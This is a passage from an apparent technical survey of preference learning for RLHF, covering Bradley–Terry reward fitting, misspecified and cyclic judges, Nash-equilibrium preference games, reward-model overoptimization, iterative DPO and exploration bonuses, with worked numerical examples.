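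for every pair that occurs in a given context. The reward is then log h.

One way to guarantee this without a judge is to draw the winner from a distribution p₊ and the loser, independently, from another distribution p₋. The ratio above becomes [p₊(a)/p₋(a)] / [p₊(b)/p₋(b)], so the reward is log[p₊(a)/p₋(a)]. If a developer takes all the "good" answers from one language model and all the "bad" ones from another, the fitted reward measures how much more likely the first model is than the second to write a given answer, which may differ from how much people like it.

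Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence as a diagnostic, and they warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified when, for example, someone produced the winner by editing the loser. But independence is sufficient but not necessary for a good fit. Suppose judges compare only A with B and C with D. Knowing that A won then reveals that B lost, so independence fails completely, yet suitable rewards reproduce both win rates exactly. This is consistent with their theorem, which establishes only that some independent distribution has the same preference probabilities. A failed test could therefore result from the pairing of the responses rather than from a fault in the judge.

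Pukdee and colleagues simulate a misspecified fit with 16 random items, which serve as both contexts and responses. A small neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, and the true score of a response in a context is the cosine similarity of their two lists. They then alter the preference probabilities so that no rewards can reproduce them under the Bradley–Terry model, but the original scores remain the closest fit. They train networks of the same design on labels drawn from the original and the altered probabilities.

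| Comparisons | Reward error, Bradley–Terry judge | Reward error, altered judge | Probability error, Bradley–Terry judge | Probability error, altered judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward error, the root-mean-square distance from the original scores, shrinks about equally fast for both judges. The apparent advantage of the altered judge in the last row is within the noise. The predicted probabilities stay much further from the truth under the altered judge, as the theory requires. But the experiment keeps the sampling of pairs fixed, so it doesn't test the part of the theory that matters most to an online learner, whose pairs change as its policy changes.

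How quickly a fit finds the right order of responses depends on the margins between rewards and on connectivity, a measure of how well errors on the collected pairs reveal errors on the pairs used for testing. In the simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was poor, but good connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the losers' distribution to improve connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

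The same pattern appeared when Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following prompts. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2 per cent of the time. The SHP model was right 78.4 per cent of the time, while the models trained on the safety-oriented PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF reached 74.8 and 74.0 per cent, although their datasets had larger margins than SHP. Connectivity explains SHP's lead over those two but not their order, since HH-RLHF had about four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but scored slightly lower. The test labels came from another reward model, which scores each answer with a single number, so this test could not have detected cycles in preferences.

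### A population with two kinds of judge

A fit can also mislead when it reproduces every probability perfectly. Suppose that 40 per cent of judges prefer A to B with log-odds of 6, and the other 60 per cent prefer B to A with log-odds of 2. On average, A's reward is higher by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But A wins a comparison with a random judge with probability

0.4 × σ(6) + 0.6 × σ(−2) = 0.399 + 0.072 = 0.471.

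The fit therefore puts B ahead by log(0.529/0.471) = 0.12. This happens because σ is nearly flat at large values. A judge with log-odds of 6 already chooses A 99.8 per cent of the time, so a stronger preference adds almost no wins. Even if the minority's log-odds rose to 60, A would still win fewer than half of the comparisons.

With a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the greedy learner converges to a policy that chooses B with probability 0.53, whereas the best policy for the average reward chooses A with probability 0.77. The KL-regularized regret against the average reward is then 0.207 per round, or about 2,070 after 10,000 rounds, and the temperature-zero regret is 1.2 per round. Both cumulative regrets grow linearly with time. Optimism would not help, because the error remains even as the learner's uncertainty about the pooled preference vanishes.

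*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) treats this problem as one of hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but is missing from the learner's data (here, the judge's group). It estimates a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. With only these two responses and one anonymous label per judge, though, no method could recover the two groups, because a population in which everyone prefers B with log-odds of 0.12 would produce the same data. The learner would need several labels from each judge, or some sign of each judge's group.

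Whether A is the better answer is also debatable. Log-odds measure how consistently a judge chooses, and a consistent judge may be more attentive than others without caring more about the outcome. Someone who doubts that log-odds are comparable between people could reasonably side with the majority and pick B. The example shows that a Bradley–Terry fit does not maximize average reward, but it doesn't establish whether it should.

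With more than two responses and all pairs compared equally often, the fit ranks responses by average win rate, because a higher fitted reward always means more expected wins. This is the Borda count from voting theory. A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding a losing candidate can change the winner.

### Greedy learning without a reward

One response to these problems is to give up the latent reward and learn the preference probabilities directly. A general preference model assigns a probability P(a ≻ b | x) to every pair and requires only that P(a ≻ b | x) and P(b ≻ a | x) sum to one. In a cycle there is no best response, so the learner needs another target. The usual choice treats alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that the judge prefers. The first player's payoff is

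J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − (1/η) · KL(π₁ ‖ π0) + (1/η) · KL(π₂ ‖ π0),

where P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the probability that a response from π₁ beats one from π₂. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this regularized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating. By symmetry both players use the same policy there, and the payoff is 1/2.

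The best reply to an opponent π is a KL-tilted policy whose "reward" for a response is its chance of beating π. At equilibrium a policy is the best reply to itself, so

π(a | x) ∝ π0(a | x) · exp(η · P(a ≻ π | x)).

Greedy learning now fits P by maximum likelihood, computes the equilibrium of the fitted game as if the fit were correct, and draws the next response from that equilibrium. A round's regret is 1/2 minus the policy's payoff against the opponent that best exploits it. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye et al., 2024) uses the same criterion and calls a policy ε-approximate if no opponent can push its payoff more than ε below the equilibrium value.

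The change of target matters even when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the equilibrium gives them probabilities of 0.269, 0.328 and 0.404. The KL-tilted policy for the rewards themselves gives 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Win probabilities vary less than rewards, so the game's solution is closer to the reference policy at the same η. A regret curve from one setting therefore can't be compared directly with one from the other.

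Wu and colleagues prove that greedy regret in this game grows like d · log(NT/p), where d is again an Eluder dimension and the true P is one of N candidates. As in the Bradley–Terry case, the KL penalty keeps every possible equilibrium within a factor of exp(η) of the reference policy. This bound needs no assumption about the range of rewards, because a win probability always lies between 0 and 1.

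The constant is much larger, however. The proof multiplies the logarithm by 4η · exp(3η) · (4η² · exp(6η) + 1), which is about 130,000 at η = 1, compared with 80 in the printed Bradley–Terry proof. The regret of a round can't exceed 1/2 + η/8, and with 100 candidates, p = 0.05 and d = 1, the bound drops below that maximum only after nearly five million rounds. For a fixed dataset with perfect coverage, the corresponding theorem requires about 73 million labels to get within 0.01 of equilibrium at η = 1, compared with 92,000 for the Bradley–Terry theorem.

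### The general-preference simulation

To test the online result, Wu and colleagues keep the contexts and the six fixed responses of their Bradley–Terry testbed but replace the hidden table of 25 weights with a 5 × 5 × 5 array M of 125 weights, all drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each context x turns the array into a 5 × 5 table xM, and the judge prefers a to b with probability

a′(xM)b / [a′(xM)b + b′(xM)a].

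The equilibrium has no closed-form solution, so the program finds it by iteration. It starts from some policy, calculates how often each response would beat that policy, tilts the reference policy accordingly, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Wu and colleagues report that this converged in their experiment, but it does not always converge. In the perfect cycle with win rates of 0.9, the equilibrium is the uniform policy, but for η above about 4.3 the iteration spirals away from it unless it starts there exactly.

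The optimistic alternative proposed by Ye and colleagues is hard to compute, so Wu and colleagues use a tournament instead. The learner draws its first response from the current greedy policy, then draws either one or three candidates from the same policy and keeps the best as its second response. With one candidate there is nothing to select, so that version differs from the greedy learner only in drawing its second response from the current policy instead of the reference policy.

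The results resembled those for the Bradley–Terry judge, with slightly higher regret for the greedy learner than for the tournament learners. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, but the judge they describe makes the task undemanding. Averaged over random draws of the testbed, its preference probabilities differ from 0.5 by only about 1.7 percentage points (root mean square). This is because a′(xM)b and b′(xM)a are both sums of 125 positive products. Each sum averages about 7.8, but the two typically differ by only about 0.5.

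A policy that always followed a uniform reference policy would therefore lose only about 0.00005 per round at η = 1, or 0.05 over 1,000 rounds. A judge would have to compare a typical pair directly about 3,500 times before the better response led by two standard errors. Most of the regret in such a run would come from noise in the learner's estimates, and hardly any from failing to explore.

This judge also stays close to a latent reward. If each response is written as a typical response plus a deviation, the log-odds split into a difference between two rewards and a remainder that can produce cycles. For random draws, the reward difference accounts for about 90 per cent of the average squared log-odds. The simulation thus shows that the greedy method runs properly with a general preference model, but a judge with strong cycles would be a much harder test. One could build such a judge by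 drawing the weights from −1 to 1 and passing a′(xM)b − b′(xM)a through σ.

### Bilinear preferences

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model of nearly that form. Each response has a list of d features φ, and

P(a ≻ b | x) = μ(φ(x, a)′ Θ φ(x, b)),

where μ is an increasing function such as σ and Θ is a skew-symmetric matrix, so that exchanging a and b reverses the sign. The rank of Θ, at most 2r, limits how complicated the preferences can be.

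A Θ of rank 2 is enough to produce the perfect cycle. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a unit circle, their two coordinates are the features, and Θ has off-diagonal entries of 2.54 and −2.54, then each response beats the next one around the circle with log-odds of 2.20. Rank 2 is also enough for the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards if one feature is constant, because φ(a)′Θφ(b) can then equal r(a) − r(b).

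Their main theorem bounds the regret of a round by a constant times the squared error of the estimated Θ, measured on responses from the learner's policy. The proof compares the greedy policy with the opponent that exploits it best:

1. In the fitted game, the greedy policy guarantees itself a payoff of 1/2. Its true regret is therefore at most the amount by which the fit overstates its payoff against that opponent.
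2. If the opponent used the greedy policy too, skew-symmetry would make the leading term of this error zero. The term is therefore at most the estimation error times the distance between the two policies.
3. The penalty makes it expensive for the opponent to move away from the greedy policy, so the square of that distance is at most a constant times η times the regret.
4. Writing X for the regret and E for the estimation error, and leaving out constants, these steps give X ≤ E · √(ηX) + E². This is possible only if X is at most of order (1 + η) · E².

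Step 3 works for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that grows at least quadratically as policies move further apart. The fast rate therefore doesn't depend on the special algebra of the KL divergence, which Wu and colleagues use in their proof.

To turn this into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues assume that some exploration policy produces features in every direction. The learner draws one response from the greedy equilibrium and the other from the exploration policy. Its regret is then at most of order

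η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C or d² · √T · log T / √C,

whichever is smaller, where C measures how well the exploration policy covers the least covered direction. Neither expression grows exponentially with η, and the second doesn't depend on η at all. The exploration policy supplies the variety that Wu and colleagues had to extract from the KL-tilted policy, much as the uniform reference draw did in the Bradley–Terry testbed.

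The dimension d matters more. Because the features have length at most 1, 1/C is at least d, so the first bound grows at least as fast as d⁵. With 25 features, as in the Bradley–Terry testbed, that factor alone is almost 10 million. A second algorithm explores for a fixed period, fits a low-rank Θ and then follows the resulting equilibrium for the remaining rounds. Its regret is of order √(ηrT)/C², up to a logarithmic factor. This bound has no explicit powers of d but still depends on d through C. Lee and colleagues illustrate their bounds with numerical experiments that they describe as preliminary.

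### A Bradley–Terry learner with the wrong judge

The logarithmic guarantee for greedy learning thus extends to judges without a latent reward, as long as the learner's class contains the judge's true preferences. The bound on temperature-zero regret has no direct counterpart for these judges, because their preferences can form a cycle, in which no response is best.

When the judge doesn't follow a Bradley–Terry model, the proofs fail at their first step, because they rely on the truth being a candidate with a high likelihood and every candidate is now wrong. The greedy policy also decides which pairs the judge compares, which changes the weights in the formula for the limit. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.95. With equal numbers of each pair, B has the highest average win rate, and the fit gives it a reward 0.22 higher than A's, although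 A beats both B and C more often than not. Without C, the fit would rank A first.

With a uniform reference policy, Wu and colleagues' sampling rule makes the learner compare the responses it rates highly more often than the rest. We can solve for the fixed point, where the policy generates a mix of pairs that leads back to the same policy. At η = 1, B is still ahead there, but only by 0.04. Above an η of about 1.6, C appears so seldom that A takes the lead. The regularization parameter therefore changes the order of the reward estimates, when it should affect only how the learner uses them. The equilibrium of the true preference game also changes which response it favours, but at an η of about 2.0, so for η between 1.6 and 2.0 the two methods favour different responses even with unlimited data.

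Neither of Wu and colleagues' simulations covers this case, because in both the learner uses the same model class that generated its labels. Pukdee and colleagues' experiment uses a Bradley–Terry learner with a judge outside its class, but it fixes the sampling of pairs and has no policy. A direct test would run the greedy Bradley–Terry loop against a judge whose cyclic component the researcher can increase gradually from zero, and measure the regret in the preference game. If the argument above is right, the regret should eventually grow in proportion to T whenever the loop's limiting policy differs from the equilibrium. Because the two targets differ at the same η, part of that regret would arise even with a perfect Bradley–Terry judge, so the test would also need a baseline run without cycles.

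## Experiments with language models and simulated judges

In the simulations so far, the learner chose among a few responses and usually knew the features that determined their rewards. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of answers and must learn which properties of an answer matter. If a program does the judging, researchers can study such a learner and still know the true reward. The judge is usually a large reward model, called the gold reward model, that is trained beforehand and then frozen, and its scores count as the true reward. A smaller network, the proxy, is trained only on labels from the gold model. The experimenter then optimizes a policy against the proxy and scores the policy's answers with the gold model.

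An earlier example of this approach in robotics is B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2021. It used simulated walking and manipulation tasks with a known reward, and simulated teachers compared pairs of short clips. Some teachers always chose the better clip, while others followed a Bradley–Terry rule, made random mistakes, skipped pairs or gave more weight to the end of a clip.

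### Exact labels and noisy labels

Many experimenters use exact labels, which always name the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. Others draw labels from the Bradley–Terry rule, so the weaker answer sometimes wins. A learner cannot recover the size of the reward gaps from exact labels. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, exact labels make C win every comparison it appears in, so the likelihood has no finite maximum and the estimated gaps keep growing as long as training continues. A greedy learner ends up answering only with C, which gives it a temperature-zero regret of zero but a KL-regularized regret of 0.408 per round at η = 1. Exact labels are therefore suitable for testing whether a learner finds the best answer, but a fair test of KL-regularized regret needs Bradley–Terry noise.

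Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. Their argument holds for a learner that always gives its top-ranked answer, but not for a KL-tilted policy, which depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Cubing the rewards in the example gives 0, 1 and 8, which preserves the order but adds 0.40 to the KL-regularized regret in every round at η = 1.

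Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise. They report that the classifiers were effective. The runs vary the annotations used to train a reward model, so they test the fitting step of greedy learning but not the online loop.

In their noise model, the judge labels a pair correctly with probability σ(kΔ), where Δ is the size of the reward difference and k measures the judge's skill. At k = 0 the labels are random, and as k grows they become exact. If k = 1 and reward differences between random answers are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the judge is right about 67.5 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 3.2 it is right 84.3 per cent of the time. (The paper gives these figures for the variance of a single answer's reward, but its formula yields them for the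 variance of the difference.)

Sun and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, labels are more accurate when judges compare answers to different prompts, because the rewards then tend to differ more. But if rewards vary more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt, the label mostly reflects which prompt is easier to answer well. That doesn't help a policy choose among answers to one prompt, because the prompt's difficulty affects them all equally.

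### Optimizing too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model to study what happens when a policy is optimized too hard against a proxy reward model. They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, an effect they called overoptimization.

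For example, the earlier estimates of 0, 1.4 and 1.2 for A, B and C wrongly rank B above C. The table gives the average reward of the greedy KL-tilted policy.

| η | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.12 |

At small η the policy mainly moves away from A, which the estimates correctly rank last, but at large η it mainly moves from C to B, which is a mistake. Greedy learning on a fixed dataset therefore overoptimizes when η is too large for the accuracy of the fit. An online learner would keep comparing B with C and could correct the error.

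For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The gain disappears entirely at log d = a/b, where d is e times as large and the KL divergence 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

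Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the curve to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve.

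### What additional labels achieve

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, responses have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation s, and only a share p of all responses suits a given prompt. After M comparisons, a policy within a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can gain at most

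s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M arises because M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and the learner has no information about the others. The best of n Gaussian draws lies roughly s · √(2 log n) above the mean, so additional labels raise this limit very slowly. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it from 3.77s to 5.16s above the mean. The formula also implies that K should grow only in line with log M, since moving further from the reference policy than the labels support brings no gain.

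To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied each proxy to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N sampling reached for any N.

For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in this peak, compared with 99.0 for log M and 80.3 for √M. When Bradley–Terry noise reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels, log M fitted slightly better, at 95.4 per cent compared with 95.1 for √(log M). Neither difference between √(log M) and log M was statistically significant. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. The experiment therefore firmly establishes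 that returns diminish steeply, but supports the precise formula less strongly.

It doesn't confirm the theoretical mechanism either. In the theoretical model, a policy gains only by choosing responses that appeared in the comparisons, but the proxies were tested on new prompts. They must have gained by generalizing from other answers, which the assumption of independent rewards excludes.

This learner is greedy and uses fixed data, and its gain never levelled off. Kang's theorem, which bounds regret at temperature zero and might suggest a plateau, doesn't apply because it requires a minimum reward gap. If 8,192 answers have Gaussian rewards, the top two are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart on average, but for about one prompt in 25 they are within a hundredth of a standard deviation. Near-ties become more common as the pool of answers grows, so no fixed minimum gap is plausible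 for a language model.

### New comparisons or repeated ones

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the greedy online loop in a language model. It studies iterative DPO, a version of the loop that draws both answers from the current policy and fits DPO to a new batch of labels each round.

Their theory assumes a Bradley–Terry judge and a reward that is linear in known features. Under these assumptions, each sufficiently large batch brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch covers the important responses better and reduces the error further. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, R the largest possible distance between the two in parameter space, and ε the allowed error. Up to constants and minor logarithmic factors, a fixed dataset needs C/ε² labels in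 the worst case, while the online loop needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 labels for the fixed dataset and about 3,400 for the online loop.

Kim and colleagues started their main experiment from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and used a published reward model as the judge. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following. The starting model scored 31.97 per cent. REBEL is a related method that fits reward differences directly.

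| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 | – | – | 41.26 |
| REBEL | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 | 33.85 |
| REBEL, calibrated | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 | – |

DPO scored 4.2 points higher with new comparisons than with repeated passes over old ones, or 2.4 points higher without the length correction. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. A smaller experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, repeated five times, gave the same result. The online learner improved over five rounds, while the offline learner levelled off and began to decline after its first pass over the data.

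These results agree with the prediction that a greedy learner gathers useful data without deliberate exploration. But in the summarization experiment, the online learner received five sets of labels, while the offline learner received one set and used it five times, so part of the online learner's advantage could come from having more labels. Training an offline learner on five times as many comparisons from the starting policy would separate the effect of more labels from the effect of collecting data online. Because all the learners were greedy, the experiments can't show whether an optimistic learner would have done better.

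### Moving the reference policy

REBEL's scores fell slightly after the third round. The 0.9-point decline could easily be chance, since AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, but Kim and colleagues had predicted it. In every round, REBEL measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. If each fit is perfect, each round multiplies the current policy by exp(ηr), so after k rounds the policy is optimal for kη instead of η. In the three-response example at η = 1, three rounds raise the probability of C from 0.665 to 0.950, and the resulting policy has a per-round KL-regularized regret of 0.253, even though the learner knows the rewards exactly. Before each new round, the calibrated version subtracts from the reward the change already made to the policy, and its scores rose throughout.

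*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this feedback more generally. In each round, the reference policy is a mixture of the current policy, with weight α, and the original policy, with weight 1 − α. The judge's pairs come from another mixture, in which the current policy has weight λ. Wu and colleagues keep the reference fixed, which corresponds to α = 0.

With a Bradley–Terry judge, unlimited data and DPO, the policy for α < 1 converges to the solution of log π = α · log π + (1 − α) · log π0 + ηr, up to a constant. This is the KL-tilted policy for η/(1 − α), so α = 0.6 multiplies the effective η by 2.5. At α = 1 the effective η grows without bound, and the policy collapses onto the best response. The sampling weight λ has no effect because the fit is well-specified.

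Chen and colleagues tested their theory on tables of preference probabilities, without training a language model. They built the tables from human ratings of four answers per prompt in HelpSteer, a public dataset, and applied the update formulas to them for 3,000 rounds. One illustrative table corresponds exactly to a Bradley–Terry judge with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. On this table, λ had little effect on DPO, as the calculation above implies. At η = 2, raising α from 0 to 0.6 should increase the probability of the best response from 0.776 to 0.987. Across 4,924 tables with consistent rankings, larger values of α and η drove the policy towards a single answer, mostly under Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses the preference probabilities directly.

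In the 118 tables with cycles, larger values often made the policy oscillate for ever. For a symmetrical cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + c, Chen and colleagues prove that the IPO update is unstable if

α² + c²η²λ²/3 > 1.

For win rates of 0.9 with a fixed reference policy and λ = 1, this gives η > 4.3, which is also the threshold for the iteration in Wu and colleagues' general-preference simulation. At α = 0.9, the threshold falls to 1.9. The cycles in the HelpSteer tables are partly artificial because the program randomly chose for each pair whether to compare helpfulness or some other quality.

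Most of these runs use exact preference probabilities, so they don't test how fast a greedy learner learns. They do show how much the theory depends on keeping the reference policy fixed, which seems like a minor detail in the small testbed. The logarithmic bound assumes this, and a training program that keeps updating the reference policy optimizes for a different target.

### Adding an exploration bonus

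Several methods add optimism to online preference training. One of them, VPO, chooses the reward function that maximizes the log-likelihood of the labels plus a weighted bonus. The bonus is the highest penalized reward that a policy could achieve under that reward function. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so VPO measures the bonus relative to the average reward of a fixed baseline policy. When the weight is zero, VPO reduces to greedy learning.

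Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that such a bonus can prevent useful exploration. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and two others have 0, and the baseline policy mostly gives the good response. If the learner hasn't yet seen the good response, it can increase the bonus by assigning that response a low reward, because this lowers the baseline policy's average reward. It then draws both responses in each pair from a policy that almost never produces the good one, so it keeps comparing the two bad ones. With probability at least 0.16, the learner loses at least 0.5 in penalized reward in every round after the first until about exp(ηr_max)/2 rounds have passed, where r_max is the largest reward it can assign. At η = 10 and r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds. A greedy learner that shrinks its estimates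 slightly towards a common value would soon try the good response.

A natural remedy is to draw the second response from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do. Li and Yan treat two other optimistic methods, XPO and SELM, as versions of this approach and find that it also has a weakness. If the reference policy nearly always gives a very bad response, every good response beats it, and the labels hardly distinguish one good response from another. With reward gaps of 8 and 6, for example, the bad response wins about once in 3,000 comparisons against the best response and about once in 400 against the second-best. The choice of pairs causes this problem, so a greedy learner would face it as well. The small testbed avoids it by using a uniform reference policy.

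Li and Yan's method compares responses from two successive policies. Their regret bound has no exponential factor, but it grows like T^(2/3) at η = 1 and roughly like √T at η = 10, much faster than the logarithmic bound proved for greedy learning. These results all concern small bandit problems. To test whether a bonus helps a language model, one could run VPO once with the bonus weight set to zero and once with a positive weight, using the same starting model, gold judge and number of labels.

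Drawing more answers is a cruder way to explore, and it can make results worse when the judge is a programmed rule. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies iterative DPO for mathematics. With 16 sampled answers per problem, the model improved early but then overfit. It also moved further from the reference policy than under the paper's own method, which repairs and filters answers (a KL divergence of 0.0071 against 0.0029). The paper attributes this to answers that reach the correct result by faulty reasoning, which appear more often in larger samples. A rule that checks only the result rewards these answers, so the programmed reward differs from the true one.

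### Measuring regret in a language model

None of these language-model experiments reports regret. KL-regularized regret is hard to measure mainly because it requires the best policy's value, (1/η) · log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(ηr) over all the answers the reference policy might write. An experimenter has to estimate this average from a sample of answers, and when η is large, the average depends on answers too rare to appear in the sample.

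If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the best policy lies at a KL divergence of η²s²/2 from the reference policy, and a reliable estimate needs roughly exp(η²s²/2) samples. Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 answers per prompt, which is enough for ηs up to about 4. Kim and colleagues trained DPO at η = 10 and η = 20. With s = 1, even η = 10 would require about e^50 samples. The factor exp(2η) in the greedy bounds also exceeds 100 million at η = 10, so the existing theory guarantees almost nothing at the settings that developers use.

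The difficulty disappears if the experimenter treats the sampled answers as the only possible ones. Aouad and colleagues already do this in one analysis, where they reweight the 8,192 answers by the exponential of the proxy's score and calculate the resulting gold reward and KL divergence exactly. Using the gold score instead of the proxy's score would give the best policy for the pool, and therefore the KL-regularized regret. The temperature-zero regret would be the highest gold score in the pool minus the gold score of the answer the proxy scores highest. These figures would describe a single fit to fixed data. To test greedy learning itself, the experimenter would also have to let the learner choose which answers in the pool to compare, refit the proxy after each batch, and compare the results with those of an optimistic learner given the same number of labels.

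## Do real judgments follow the model?

The gold reward models of the previous section give each answer a single score, so their preferences cannot form a cycle, and the experimenter decides how much noise to add. When people or language models pick the better of two answers, their preferences may form cycles, and the experimenter doesn't set the noise. But researchers can test each assumption of the Bradley–Terry model against the labels they give.

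### Tests of the assumptions

Testing additivity takes three responses. Suppose that A beats B in 73 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 73 per cent. Under the model, odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C 88 per cent of the time. If A beats C only 80 per cent of the time, the observed log-odds are 1.39 instead of the predicted 1.99. The variance of an observed log-odds is about 1/[n · p(1 − p)] for n comparisons with win rate p. The discrepancy of 0.60 is therefore only 1.5 standard errors with 100 comparisons of each pair, which is too little to reject the model, and 3.0 standard errors with 400 of each pair.

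Cycles are easy to count but harder to interpret, because noise produces them too. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a Bradley–Terry judge compares each pair once, the verdicts form a cycle 12.7 per cent of the time. Coin flips form one 25 per cent of the time. Additivity is equivalent to

P(A ≻ B) · P(B ≻ C) · P(C ≻ A) = P(B ≻ A) · P(C ≻ B) · P(A ≻ C),

so with independent labels a Bradley–Terry judge goes round the cycle in both directions equally often. A judge who strongly favours one direction breaks the model, whereas a high total may only mean that the responses are close.

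Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical summary of the total by Kendall and Smith. If a judge compares every pair of n items once and item i wins sᵢ times, the number of cyclic triples is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. It equals 1 if there are no cycles. When there are many items, it is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cyclic.

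A calibration check groups held-out comparisons by predicted probability and compares the predictions in each group with the observed win rate. This can miss a serious failure. In the perfect cycle described earlier, the fit predicts 0.5 for every pair, although one response in each pair wins with probability 0.9. If the program lists the two responses in random order, the first wins half of all comparisons, so the fit looks perfectly calibrated unless one checks each pair, or at least each type of pair, separately.

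Agreement between judges measures the noise in their verdicts. If one response beats another with probability p, two independent verdicts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If people agree with their own earlier verdicts more often than with other people's, they probably have different rewards.

An experimenter can measure the effect of position by showing the judge each pair in both orders. If A wins 80 per cent of the time when the judge reads it first and 60 per cent when the judge reads it second, its log-odds of winning are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, estimates the reward difference, and half the difference between them, 0.49, is the position effect.

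The method in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) shows a model judge each pair in both orders, keeps the verdict if the two agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. If the two verdicts are independent, A then wins 70 per cent of the time, the average of its 80 and 60 per cent win rates in the two orders. Dropping the conflicting verdicts instead would remove the position effect completely, but A would win 86 per cent of the remaining comparisons. The log-odds would be 1.79, twice the reward difference, so a KL-tilted policy would behave as if η were twice as large.

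### What people's choices track

Even if people's choices follow a logistic rule, they may depend on a different quantity from the one the researcher assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two candidates for that quantity when people judge short clips of behaviour. The usual candidate is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. The alternative is regret, which measures how far the clip's actions fall short of the best possible ones and so also accounts for how good the final situation is.

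The follow-up paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example with two clips in which every step has a reward of −1. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but in one the agent moves toward the goal, and in the other it makes only bad moves, which give that clip a regret of 4. The partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people choose the better clip with probability σ(4) = 0.98.

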